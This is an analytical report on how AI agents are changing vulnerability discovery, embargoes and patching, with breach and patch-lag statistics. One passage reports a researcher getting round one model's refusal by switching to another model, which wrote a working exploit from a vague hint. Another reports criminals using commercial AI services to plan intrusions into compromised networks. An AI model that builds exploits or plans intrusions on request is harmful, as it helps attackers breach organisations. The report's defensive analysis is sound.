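When flaws are discovered faster, many go through this process at once. Little's law, from the mathematics of queues, is that the average number of items waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. A firm that receives ten fixes a month and takes a month to install each has ten known flaws open at any time. If agents raise the supply to 50 fixes a month and the firm still takes a month to install each, it has 50 open. To get back to ten, it would have to install each fix within about six days. An increase on that scale is realistic. Oracle's July update was nearly five times as large as the one a year earlier, although no customer runs every Oracle product.

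In the example of the two firms, too, the extra 38 zero-days add 3,420 flaw-days to the careless firm's exposure, and two thirds of these come after a fix exists. A surge in zero-days would therefore hurt organisations that patch slowly mostly through flaws that had become known, while it would hurt those that patch quickly almost entirely through flaws that were still unknown.

Attackers have so far made little visible use of the flaws that Anthropic's search has made public. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of 442 (0.45%), one in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, and one in Rejetto HTTP File Server. This low rate is reassuring about how often attackers turn published flaws into attacks, at least in the first months. But it is weak evidence about what they would do with zero-days that they had found and kept to themselves, because defenders found these flaws first and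 could publish a fix.

In the longer term, fixing flaws should leave fewer for attackers to find. This helps most if attackers' and defenders' agents tend to notice the same mistakes, because each fix then removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have found. But if there are so many flaws that two searches rarely overlap, thousands of fixes may barely affect what an attacker can find next week. There is evidence of some overlap. Garrity reports that developers had already fixed 18 of Anthropic's findings before receiving the report, and that the ledger listed more than 1,600 as duplicates by November. He thinks other people found many of these while they waited in Anthropic's queue, but some may be the same flaw recorded twice.

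Programmers also keep adding new flaws, sometimes while repairing old ones. The Hacker News cites warnings from two security companies that fixes written by AI can introduce new weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult period first, but they still expect defenders to benefit most in the end, as they did from earlier automated tools for finding flaws, because developers will be able to catch mistakes before releasing code. They also write that known flaws are "in some ways" more dangerous than undiscovered ones.

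## The case that the distinction matters less than it did

People who worry most about known flaws and people who worry most about undiscovered ones agree that the release of a fix is a turning point. A third group thinks it matters less than it did, for two reasons. First, agents may be able to find a flaw from a hint while the software's maker is still preparing the fix. Second, many intruders don't use a software flaw. They get in with a stolen password, by deceiving someone or through a badly configured machine, and AI may be making those intrusions easier too.

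### When a rumour is enough

Before a fix is released, researchers and software makers keep a flaw secret under an embargo, an agreement not to disclose it until a set date. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, the blogger jericho (2026) explains that they need an embargo when a flaw affects several companies' products because, if one company releases its fix early, attackers can study it and then attack the other companies' customers.

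An embargo works only if outsiders who hear about a flaw can't easily find it. Anil Madhavapeddy, the Cambridge computer scientist whose website received suspicious probes ten minutes after developers shared a fix, tested this on the same flaw in August 2026. The flaw was in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to serve web pages, and let outsiders read files that a website was not meant to share. According to Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL (2026), the developers received a report of the flaw on 11 August, published their proposed fix on 14 August and released the corrected version on 20 August.

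Madhavapeddy gave his own agents only a rough idea of the flaw. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, but its safeguards didn't prevent an exploit, because he could switch to another company's model. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote one in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Schneier on Security quotes his conclusion that he "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available".

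This was a single experiment on a simple, familiar kind of mistake. Madhavapeddy also knew the code and the answer, so his vague description may have been more helpful than a stranger's rumour. But an attacker can set agents to work on every rumour and needs only a few rumours to lead to a flaw.

Bruce Schneier agrees that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for an agent to find it. The programmer Simon Willison, writing on his blog, thinks that such fast discovery is incompatible with the way open-source projects run embargoes, and that the projects need new procedures.

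Embargoes can also fail without a rumour, because two people may find the same flaw. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, the blogger jefftk describes a flaw that a second researcher independently reported nine hours after the first. He argues that embargoes make flaws seem less urgent than they are and limit who can help fix them. He favours very short embargoes, which would need to get even shorter as AI improves.

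The number of reports also makes flaws harder to keep secret. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on Hacker News that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the month before his post. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. In April, a contributor to a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) wrote that overloaded volunteers were breaking embargoes by accident, and that some were using public AI services to handle reports that were still secret. The contributor considered making reports public on arrival when others were probably finding the same flaw with the same AI service, so that more people could help.

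A calculation shows why they want to shorten embargoes. Let *h* be the chance on any day that an attacker learns of a secret flaw, through a leak, a rumour or an independent search. The chance of this happening during an embargo of *T* days is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>. If *h* is one in 1,000, the chance over a 90-day embargo is about 9%. If agents raise *h* to one in 50, it rises to 84%, and the maker would have to finish the fix within four or five days to bring it back to 9%.

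Shorter embargoes are also risky, because developers get less time to write and test the fix. Publishing a report immediately is riskier still, since it reveals the flaw to every attacker, most of whom might never have found it. The right embargo length depends on *h*, which is very hard to measure because attackers who find a secret flaw don't announce it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The largest recent test of an embargo involved PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites whose language is known. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, found two serious flaws in August. The pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider take over a website's server without a password. PHP's developers planned to announce the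 flaws and release fixes on 21 October at 2pm GMT.

Amazon runs decoy servers called MadPot to attract and record attacks. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, reported in *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies PHP2Shell exploitation prior to public disclosure in MadPot* that one decoy recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. The attempt came through a commercial service that hides its users' addresses. Three days later, someone leaked some details of the flaws on Hacker News. More attempts reached Amazon's decoys from about 2am on 21 October, 12 hours before the planned release, and differences between them suggested several attackers. Poireault reports that Amazon could not tell whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real website, or how the first attacker had learned of the flaws.

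Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

The attempts on 17 October and in the early hours of 21 October fit the argument that the gap is closing, but they do not show that agents closed it. Decoy server records would look the same whether the attempts came from a leak by someone inside the embargo, an independent discovery or an agent working from a hint. Attackers also managed to target flaws that were not yet public before agents were good at it. *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, reports that the same decoys caught attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's products in 2025, before the flaw was public.

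Attempted attacks also do not always succeed. As Google noted, most of the hundreds of supposed PHP exploits that appeared after the fix did not work. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, quotes a vice-president of Germany's cyber agency who had expected attackers to succeed much faster. Five days after the release, there was still no public report of a successful break-in, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

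Skilled researchers had done better. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said that his team built a working exploit in less than a day. The security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that it kept private, and its chief executive said it worked on ordinary servers under normal conditions. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys, though he had set up the decoys in a way that made success easier.

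CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were exploiting the flaws. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the extent was unclear and that the feared mass attacks had not happened. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA gave US government agencies until that Thursday to act. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries.

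The two cases suggest that the gap is closing faster for flaws that are easy to exploit. An agent exploited the OCaml flaw in less than a minute from a vague description, while most people who tried to exploit the PHP flaws failed, even with the finished fix to study. Secrecy may now protect an easily exploited flaw for only a few days, but when a flaw is hard to exploit, both the embargo and the first days after the fix still give defenders useful time.

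### Intrusions that need no flaw

The second argument is that some attackers don't need an exploit. The best-documented example is in AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control the traffic entering and leaving a network. The attackers looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. AWS did not see them exploit any flaw in the firewalls, so updating the devices would not have kept them out. Closing the management pages to the internet would have stopped them, and requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped them in most cases.

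The attackers left their plans and code on a server anyone could read, so AWS could see in unusual detail how they used AI. They relied on at least two commercial AI services to write programs and plan attacks. Once, they gave one of these services the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to get further into it. AWS judged the attackers' own skill to be low to medium, and thought an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

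That judgement is more convincing for what happened after the break-ins than for the break-ins themselves. Guessing passwords on a huge scale did not require AI. In 2016 a program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. AI probably helped the FortiGate attackers more once they were inside and had to find their way around hundreds of unfamiliar networks.

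According to their notes, the attackers tried to exploit several known flaws once they were inside the networks. They mostly failed, in some cases because the owners had already installed the fixes, and moved on to easier victims. Prompt patching can therefore limit the damage from an intrusion that began with a weak password.

Some skilled attackers also rely less on software flaws than they once did. AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a Russian state-backed group that came to rely mainly on badly configured devices at the edge of its victims' networks and exploited fewer flaws. AWS explains that this took fewer resources and exposed the group to less risk, which would be true with or without AI.

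The third route is deception. Moses describes a campaign in which a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service used hacked websites to trick visitors into authorising devices that the group controlled. The visitors' software worked as designed, so there was nothing to patch. Moses doesn't describe AI as playing a part in this campaign either. There is better evidence that AI is used to write deceptive messages. Otto notes that this was among the main uses of AI that Google's analysts had seen before November. But faster writing doesn't show that more people are deceived, and criminals could already send such messages in bulk.

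Agents will probably still make these attacks cheaper. The break-even calculation for small victims also applies to an agent that can research an employee and write a convincing message for a few cents. How much this matters overall depends on how often intruders already use these routes, which investigators record in breach reports.

### Why the date of the fix still matters

Even if agents often find flaws before a fix exists, unpatched machines remain a large part of the problem. In the invented Quillport example, the fix came 43 days after the report, and 1,500 of the 20,000 servers were still vulnerable at the end of the year.

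| Period when attackers could use the flaw | Exposure in server-days |
|---|---|
| An agent finds it nine days before the fix: 20,000 servers for 9 days | 180,000 |
| An agent finds it on the day of the report: 20,000 servers for 43 days | 860,000 |
| After the fix, on the slowest machines alone: 1,500 servers for 261 days | 391,500 |

If the attacker has a nine-day head start, the time the OCaml developers took from report to release, the slowest 1,500 servers alone account for more than twice as much exposure as the entire period before the fix. If the attacker's agent finds the flaw on the first day of a six-week embargo, the period before the fix accounts for more. A server-day before the fix may also be more useful to an attacker, because the best-defended organisations are still vulnerable then. The closing gap therefore strengthens the case for short embargoes, but it does little for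 the owners of the 1,500 slowest servers, who are in danger until they update.

Fixes can be slow to reach users. After the developers had fixed the OCaml flaw, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the library as vulnerable in every version it covered of Debian, a widely used Linux system. PHP has a larger problem of the same kind. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers run outdated versions, and PHP's developers no longer issue fixes for version 8.1 or anything older. The security commentator Adrian Sanabria points out that PHP is also inside old routers, storage devices and other equipment, though he considers these a low risk as long as outsiders cannot reach them.

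In October, the best response for the owner of a PHP website depended on whether a fix had been released. Before the release, the surest protection was to take the site offline, as some French public bodies and the University of Vienna did. Afterwards, owners of supported versions could install the fix, while those with older versions had to move to a newer one. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route of attack, so owners of supported versions had more work to do.

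The argument about passwords and deception is a good reason to spend less of a security budget on software flaws of either kind, but a company that has guarded its passwords well must still decide what to do about the flaws in its software.

Defenders may also find it harder to learn that a fix exists. Craig-Wood says that rclone used to wait two or three days for a CVE identifier and now waits three or four weeks, so he has to release fixes without one. A company that looks for urgent updates by CVE number could miss such a release, while an attacker's agent that reads the code would still notice the fix.

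## What breach records say about how intruders get in

Several companies study break-ins every year and record the first step each intruder took. Their reports are the best evidence of how often intruders use software flaws, but they contain much less information about whether those flaws were known or zero-days. The newest editions cover November 2024 through December 2025. Attackers did not yet have agents like the ones Google described in November 2026, so these reports mostly describe break-ins from before agents could have changed them much.

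### How often a flaw is the first step

The broadest of these studies is the Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, an American telecoms company. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. It pools records from police forces, companies that investigate break-ins and computer emergency teams around the world, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It includes over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Intruders began by exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives the previous year's figure as 20%. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

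Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients, has a narrower sample. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* covers the targeted attacks that its staff investigated in 2025. Intruders got in through an exploit in 32% of the cases where investigators could identify the first step.

IBM's *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a higher share, with exploitation of flaws accounting for 40% of the incidents. The report draws on incident response work and investigations in 2025 by X-Force, IBM's security team.

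Verizon, Mandiant and IBM all found that most intrusions begin without a software flaw (69%, 68% and 60% respectively). Even if every flaw that intruders used was already known, known flaws would have started at most 40% of break-ins. If three quarters of them were known, the share would be between 23% and 30%. So if danger is measured by the number of break-ins, the claim that it comes "mostly" from known flaws can be true only of break-ins that begin with a flaw.

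The three percentages are close together, but they come from different samples. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organised criminals had a part in 87% of the incidents in Verizon's data. Only about 30% of the attacks that Mandiant observed had a financial motive, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). Mandiant probably sees more spies, who are the intruders most likely to have zero-days.

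IBM's figure may include some weaknesses that no update would fix. IBM says that attacks on internet-facing applications rose by 44%, largely because of missing authentication controls and the use of AI to find flaws. A missing control may be a programming mistake, which the software's maker can fix, or a setting that the owner never switched on. When IBM's testers break into clients' systems with permission, they most often get in through misconfigured access controls.

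### What the other break-ins can hide

After exploits, the next most common route in Mandiant's cases was voice phishing (11%), in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access. Prior compromise (10%), stolen credentials (9%) and email phishing (6%) followed.

"Prior compromise" means that one group had broken in and passed its access to another. The label doesn't show how the first group got in, which may have been through a flaw. If every prior compromise had begun that way, flaws would have started 42% of Mandiant's cases, still less than half. The uncertainty is greater for ransomware, where attackers lock up a victim's files or systems and demand payment. Prior compromise was the first identified step in 30% of those cases, double the share in 2024.

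Cases where investigators could not tell how the intruder got in are a bigger problem for comparing known flaws with zero-days. Mandiant found that intruders who used the BRICKSTORM program had been inside a network for 393 days on average before anyone noticed. Many organisations keep records of network activity for only 90 days, so by then the evidence of how the intruder entered is gone. These intruders favour network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor, and attackers often enter such equipment through zero-days. Mandiant's 32% leaves out the untraced cases, and zero-days may well be more common among them.

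Intruders rarely got into cloud services through software flaws of any kind. SecurityWeek reports that 6% of the cloud attacks Mandiant investigated began with exploits, while 23% began with voice phishing. One likely reason is that cloud providers install most updates themselves, so their customers have fewer to miss. For a company that keeps most of its data with such providers, securing its accounts matters more than choosing whether to prepare for known flaws or zero-days.

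Verizon's 2026 edition introduced a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker uses an invented story to obtain access or information. CPO Magazine notes that this probably took a couple of percentage points from stolen credentials, but flaws would still have led by a wide margin under the old categories. Verizon attributes the rise from 20% to 31% to organisations falling behind on a growing number of urgent fixes, with only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list fully repaired. That explanation supports the view that known flaws carry most of the risk, but Verizon did not reach it by sorting break-ins into known flaws and zero-days.

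### How many exploited flaws were zero-days

Researchers who separate known flaws from zero-days usually count each flaw once, however many victims it had. Mandiant examined 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers first used 97 of them (70%) before a fix was available and 41 (30%) afterwards. For those 41, the first attack most often came within a month of the fix, and nearly always within six months.

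VulnCheck, which was sceptical about AI-assisted discovery, gets a much lower figure. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of them on or before the day the CVE record was published, up from 23.6% in 2024. The table uses counts from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) to show how old the flaws were at their first known exploitation.

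| First known exploitation, relative to CVE publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Much of the gap between 70% and 29% comes from which flaws each company counted. Mandiant included only flaws that became public in the year it studied, while VulnCheck included flaws of any age if the first sign of an attack appeared in 2025. Leaving out the 320 flaws that were more than a year old raises VulnCheck's share for 2025 from 29% to 45%. VulnCheck also covers more obscure products, including website plugins and cameras. Its 884 flaws affected products from 518 suppliers, while the 245 flaws CISA added to its catalog that year affected products from 99.

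The two firms also measure from different events. Mandiant compares the date of the first attack with the date of the fix, while VulnCheck compares it with the date the CVE record was published, which can be long after a flaw is public. Garrity warns that not every flaw in the top row was a zero-day, and says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that the actual sequence of events is more complex than the CVE date implies. VulnCheck published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 flaws. If all 81 were in the top row only because their records were late, the top row's share of the other 803 flaws would be about 22%.

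Late evidence has the opposite effect. Victims often do not say when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter, and some never find out. A flaw that a spy used secretly for a year may then look like one that attackers began using after the fix. Both errors are probably present in VulnCheck's data, and their relative size is unknown.

The lower rows of the table support those who stress known flaws. In 2025, the first known attack came more than a month after the CVE record appeared for 62% of the flaws, and in the first half of 2026 for 61%. Where a fix was available by the time the record appeared, an organisation that installed it within a month would have been protected before the first known attack.

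### Why the average time-to-exploit is negative

Mandiant and Google's threat analysts publish another statistic, the average time-to-exploit, which seems to show a larger role for zero-days. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives it as 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports an average of minus one day for 2024 and an estimate of minus seven for 2025. Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher interprets the latest figure to mean that attackers are "routinely" exploiting flaws before a patch is released.

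The average covers attacks both before and after a fix, as Vumetric's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) notes, so a few long-lived zero-days can outweigh many known flaws. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws eight days after the fix and a tenth flaw 150 days before it. The average is

(9 × 8 − 150) / 10 = −7.8 days.

Nine of the ten flaws were already known when attackers first used them, and the median, or middle value, is plus eight days. The average is close to Mandiant's estimate for 2025, but it does not describe nine of the ten flaws. Dropping the tenth would change the average to plus eight, so the rule for handling extreme cases can determine whether the average is positive or negative. Bilge and Dumitraş found in 2012 that long gaps like the tenth flaw's do occur.

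In 2023, 70% of the flaws were zero-days, yet the average was plus five days, so a positive average doesn't show that attackers usually waited for the fix. A few slow attacks on known flaws can pull the average above zero, just as a few old zero-days can pull it below.

The long decline in the average is better evidence than the fact that it turned negative. Vumetric attributes the fall up to 2023 both to a larger share of zero-days among exploited flaws and to attackers using known flaws sooner. Both changes hurt defenders, but they call for different responses, and the average does not show how much each contributed. Agents are a poor explanation for most of the decline, because 58 days of the 70-day drop had occurred by 2023, before researchers had shown that agents could exploit published flaws by themselves.

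### One flaw, several groups of attackers

The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were in software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and all three began as zero-days. The Microsoft case shows how this can still be consistent with the view of investigators who say that attackers mostly use known flaws.

At least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents, before Microsoft released patches in late July 2025. Three more groups exploited it afterwards, so their victims were attacked through a known flaw with a patch available. A study that counts flaws would still record one zero-day and no known flaws.

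If each of the five groups had broken into the same number of organisations, three fifths of the victims would have been attacked through a known flaw. The true proportion could be higher, because groups that arrive late tend to be less selective, or lower, because a group with a zero-day can choose from every installation and may hurry to use it widely before the patch appears. Similarly, several groups exploited the SAP flaw before it was patched in April 2025, and suspected Chinese spies followed later. Prompt patching could not have helped the first victims in the Oracle case either.

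The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, reported the same combination for 2023. Most of the flaws attackers exploited most often that year began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022, according to Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024). The alliance also found that attackers had the most success with a flaw in the two years after it became public.

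Ransomware data gives more reason to worry about zero-days. VulnCheck (2026) found that only a small number of new flaws were used in known ransomware incidents in 2025, but 56.4% of those were discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. Ransomware can close a hospital or a factory, so zero-days may account for more of the harm than their share of break-ins suggests. However, this figure also counts flaws rather than break-ins, and attackers may have hit most of the victims of each flaw after a fix was released.

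None of these sources gives the share of flaw-based break-ins that used a known flaw. In ordinary crime, known flaws probably account for most of them, given Verizon's diagnosis, the old flaws in VulnCheck's table and the attackers who came late to SharePoint. The case is weaker for the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigates, because the flaws it saw exploited most began as zero-days and the evidence of how the most patient intruders got in has often disappeared.

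### The first figures from 2026

The yearly breach reports can't show what AI agents have contributed to breaches, and their publishers mostly say so. Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributes most successful intrusions to human error and failures in how organisations run their systems. IBM gives AI-enabled vulnerability discovery a larger role, though it lists missing authentication controls first.

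Google's analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). The average number of exploited zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting the zero-day average from the monthly average for all exploited flaws gives a rough figure for known flaws, provided the two counts cover the same flaws.

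| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Zero-days | 8.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Known flaws (the remainder) | 2.6 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Zero-days were still the larger group in 2026, at roughly 62%, but known flaws grew faster and accounted for somewhat more than half of the increase. This fits the conclusion of Google's analysts, quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026), that the rise came from attackers rapidly turning high-risk flaws into exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

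The split between known flaws and zero-days in this growth is less certain than it looks, because Google later counted 22 exploited zero-days in August alone. Otto compares that count with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year. If "earlier" means January to July, the average for the eight months is 12.4, and zero-days account for more of the increase than known flaws do. Google's analysts may have included August in their first average, or they may have learned of more August attacks after September.

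Under either interpretation, 2026 is on course for a record number of exploited zero-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 100 in 2023, the previous high, and 78 in 2024. At 11 a month, a full year would have 132.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain August's count. If zero-days came to light independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur less than once in 400 months. But they are not independent, because attackers often combine two flaws in one exploit, as they did with SharePoint, and investigators who discover one campaign may find several zero-days at once. One month is not enough to show that agents have made zero-days plentiful, though this will become much more plausible if the next few months are similar.

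Google also found that attackers were exploiting more of the flaws it rates as high risk, up from 28 in 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or about four times as many per month. An attacker can use a flaw with this rating reliably, often on a wide scale, without overcoming any major defence. This increase may matter more for harm than the total does, though the rating is Google's own and differs from the usual severity score.

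VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) shows a smaller change. The number of newly exploited flaws was 10% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs grew by 45%. The share exploited on or before publication fell to 23.43%. The number first exploited between one and 31 days after publication reached 75 in six months, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. This is consistent with attackers getting quicker at using published flaws, but the firm's sources and the mix of products also changed, and website software supplied a third of the new cases.

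The median time from CVE publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. Part of that drop could have happened without attackers working any faster, because when many more flaws become public in a short time, recent ones make up a larger share of the flaws attackers can choose from, and the typical exploited flaw is newer. Garrity considers early exploitation steady, with roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

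Both firms looked for signs that attackers prefer flaws discovered by AI. Of 1,061 such flaws in VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. Google found that AI-discovered flaws are more serious on average. Half of the AI-discovered flaws it identified let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point their agents at the most sensitive software.

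One of those flaws was in BeyondTrust's remote-support software, which technicians use to control computers from elsewhere. An AI research agent called Hacktron found it during defensive research, and it became public in February 2026. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of the announcement and five more within seven, so a customer that took a week to act was exposed to all six.

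## How long known flaws stay open

Most organisations take much longer than a week to fix known flaws. Verizon's 2026 report gives a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to Help Net Security. An attacker whose agent can exploit a published flaw within days can therefore attack machines that are still unpatched. The danger that agents add through known flaws depends on which machines stay unpatched and for how long.

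### How researchers measure patch lag

Most of the evidence comes from scanners, programs that check a machine's software for versions with known flaws. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, an analysis by Qualys, which sells a scanner, draws on more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025. Each record covers one flaw on one machine, from the scan that first detects it until the flaw is gone.

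Researchers use such records to draw a survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still open over time. In an example from Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, a company with 100 open flaws fixes ten on the first day, so the curve falls to 90% by the end of that day. The half-life is the time the curve takes to reach 50%.

Many companies instead report the average time they took to fix a flaw, which usually leaves out every flaw they haven't fixed. Cobalt's *Half Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* reports that companies never fixed 52% of the weaknesses that hired testers had found. The average can therefore fall even when a larger share of flaws stays open. In the Qualys records, the average time from detection to repair fell from 32.0 days to 23.6 between 2024 and 2025, while the share of flaws still open 28 days after CISA listed them rose from 27% to 35%.

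Results also depend on the start date used. In 2025, 68% of the flaws in the Qualys data were still open a week after CISA listed them, compared with 60% a week after a scanner found them on the machine. Neither measure starts on the day the fix came out, so both can miss part of the delay in patching.

More seriously, scanners only cover machines that somebody has told them to check. A server that a company has forgotten it owns may stay vulnerable for years without appearing in the data. Organisations that pay for scanning are also probably better than average at patching. The true delay across all machines is therefore likely to be longer than the estimates in these studies.

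Researchers can avoid some of this bias by scanning organisations' systems from the internet. SecurityScorecard's *Fast and Frivolous* used repeated scans to study 1.6 million organisations. An outside scan can find a forgotten server, but not a machine behind a firewall. Researchers can also wrongly count a flaw as fixed when a machine stops responding, because the machine may have changed address or lost power.

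### What the records show

The roughly 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data completely fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% the year before. The median number of these flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Multiplying each year's percentage by its median gives about four completely fixed flaws per organisation in both years. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before and had more to fix.

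Qualys's analysis gives much more detail than Verizon's report, but it is not independent confirmation because Qualys supplied data for that report. The table shows the share of flaws still open at various times after CISA listed them.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
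| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The 2025 curve falls to 50% after about two and a half weeks, then flattens. Patching improved until 2024 and got worse in 2025, though it was still better than in 2022 at every point after the first week. Flaws that CISA listed late in a year were observed for less time, so the last rows look slightly better than they should.

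By the end of the 2025 observation period, owners had closed 91% of the records, which seems to conflict with Verizon's 26%. The difference is probably because Verizon counts a flaw as completely fixed only when an organisation has fixed it on every affected machine. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of repair, an organisation with 14 affected machines would completely fix only about 27% of its flaws, and an intruder may need only one unfixed machine.

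All these figures are for flaws that attackers are known to have used, which organisations have good reason to fix first. Older studies by the Cyentia Institute, a data research firm, cover flaws in general and find slower repair. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* reports that half of the flaws took at least 90 days to fix and that 18% were still open after a year. Empirical Security, which attributes its data to the same volume, puts the time to fix half of the flaws at 159 days. However, Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* reports that organisations closed half of their flaws within the first month, with 16% open for more than a year. That study covered only active machines, which may explain some of the difference. Estimates of the time to fix half of the flaws therefore vary widely, but the two figures for the share still open after a year are fairly close.

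*Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, a Cyentia Institute study of roughly 300 organisations, found that a typical organisation could fix about one in ten of its open flaws in a month, whatever its size. At that rate, if it picked flaws at random and no new ones arrived, it would need six or seven months to clear half of them. Organisations don't pick at random, but few can fix everything. The best performers fixed more than twice as many flaws as the average firm and worked three times faster.

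### Why patching slows

Companies rarely install an urgent fix everywhere at once. Staff usually try it on a few machines first, because a faulty update can stop a program the business depends on. They may then have to wait for a change window, a period when they are allowed to interrupt the service. If a factory permits interruptions on only one Sunday a month, a tested fix will wait about two weeks on average. If testing overruns by a day and misses that Sunday, the fix may wait another month.

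Some products are much harder to update than others. The third Cyentia volume found that firms took 15 times longer to fix half of the flaws in products from Oracle, HP and IBM than in Microsoft's. Microsoft's updates arrive on a regular schedule and often install themselves, while a company may have to shut down its main database to update it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found that development tools had the highest rates of unfixed machines, followed by software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. Updating that software can disturb every virtual computer running on it. Qualys found a median repair time of 232 days for one flaw in the software of Cisco's network equipment.

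A company also has to know that it runs the faulty software. Spring4Shell was a flaw in Spring, a toolkit that programmers build into other programs, so a business could be running it without having installed Spring itself. Half of the Spring4Shell repairs took about seven weeks or less, but the slowest took so long that they raised the average to 266 days. Qualys blames such delays on forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the office and equipment that departments bought without telling the security team.

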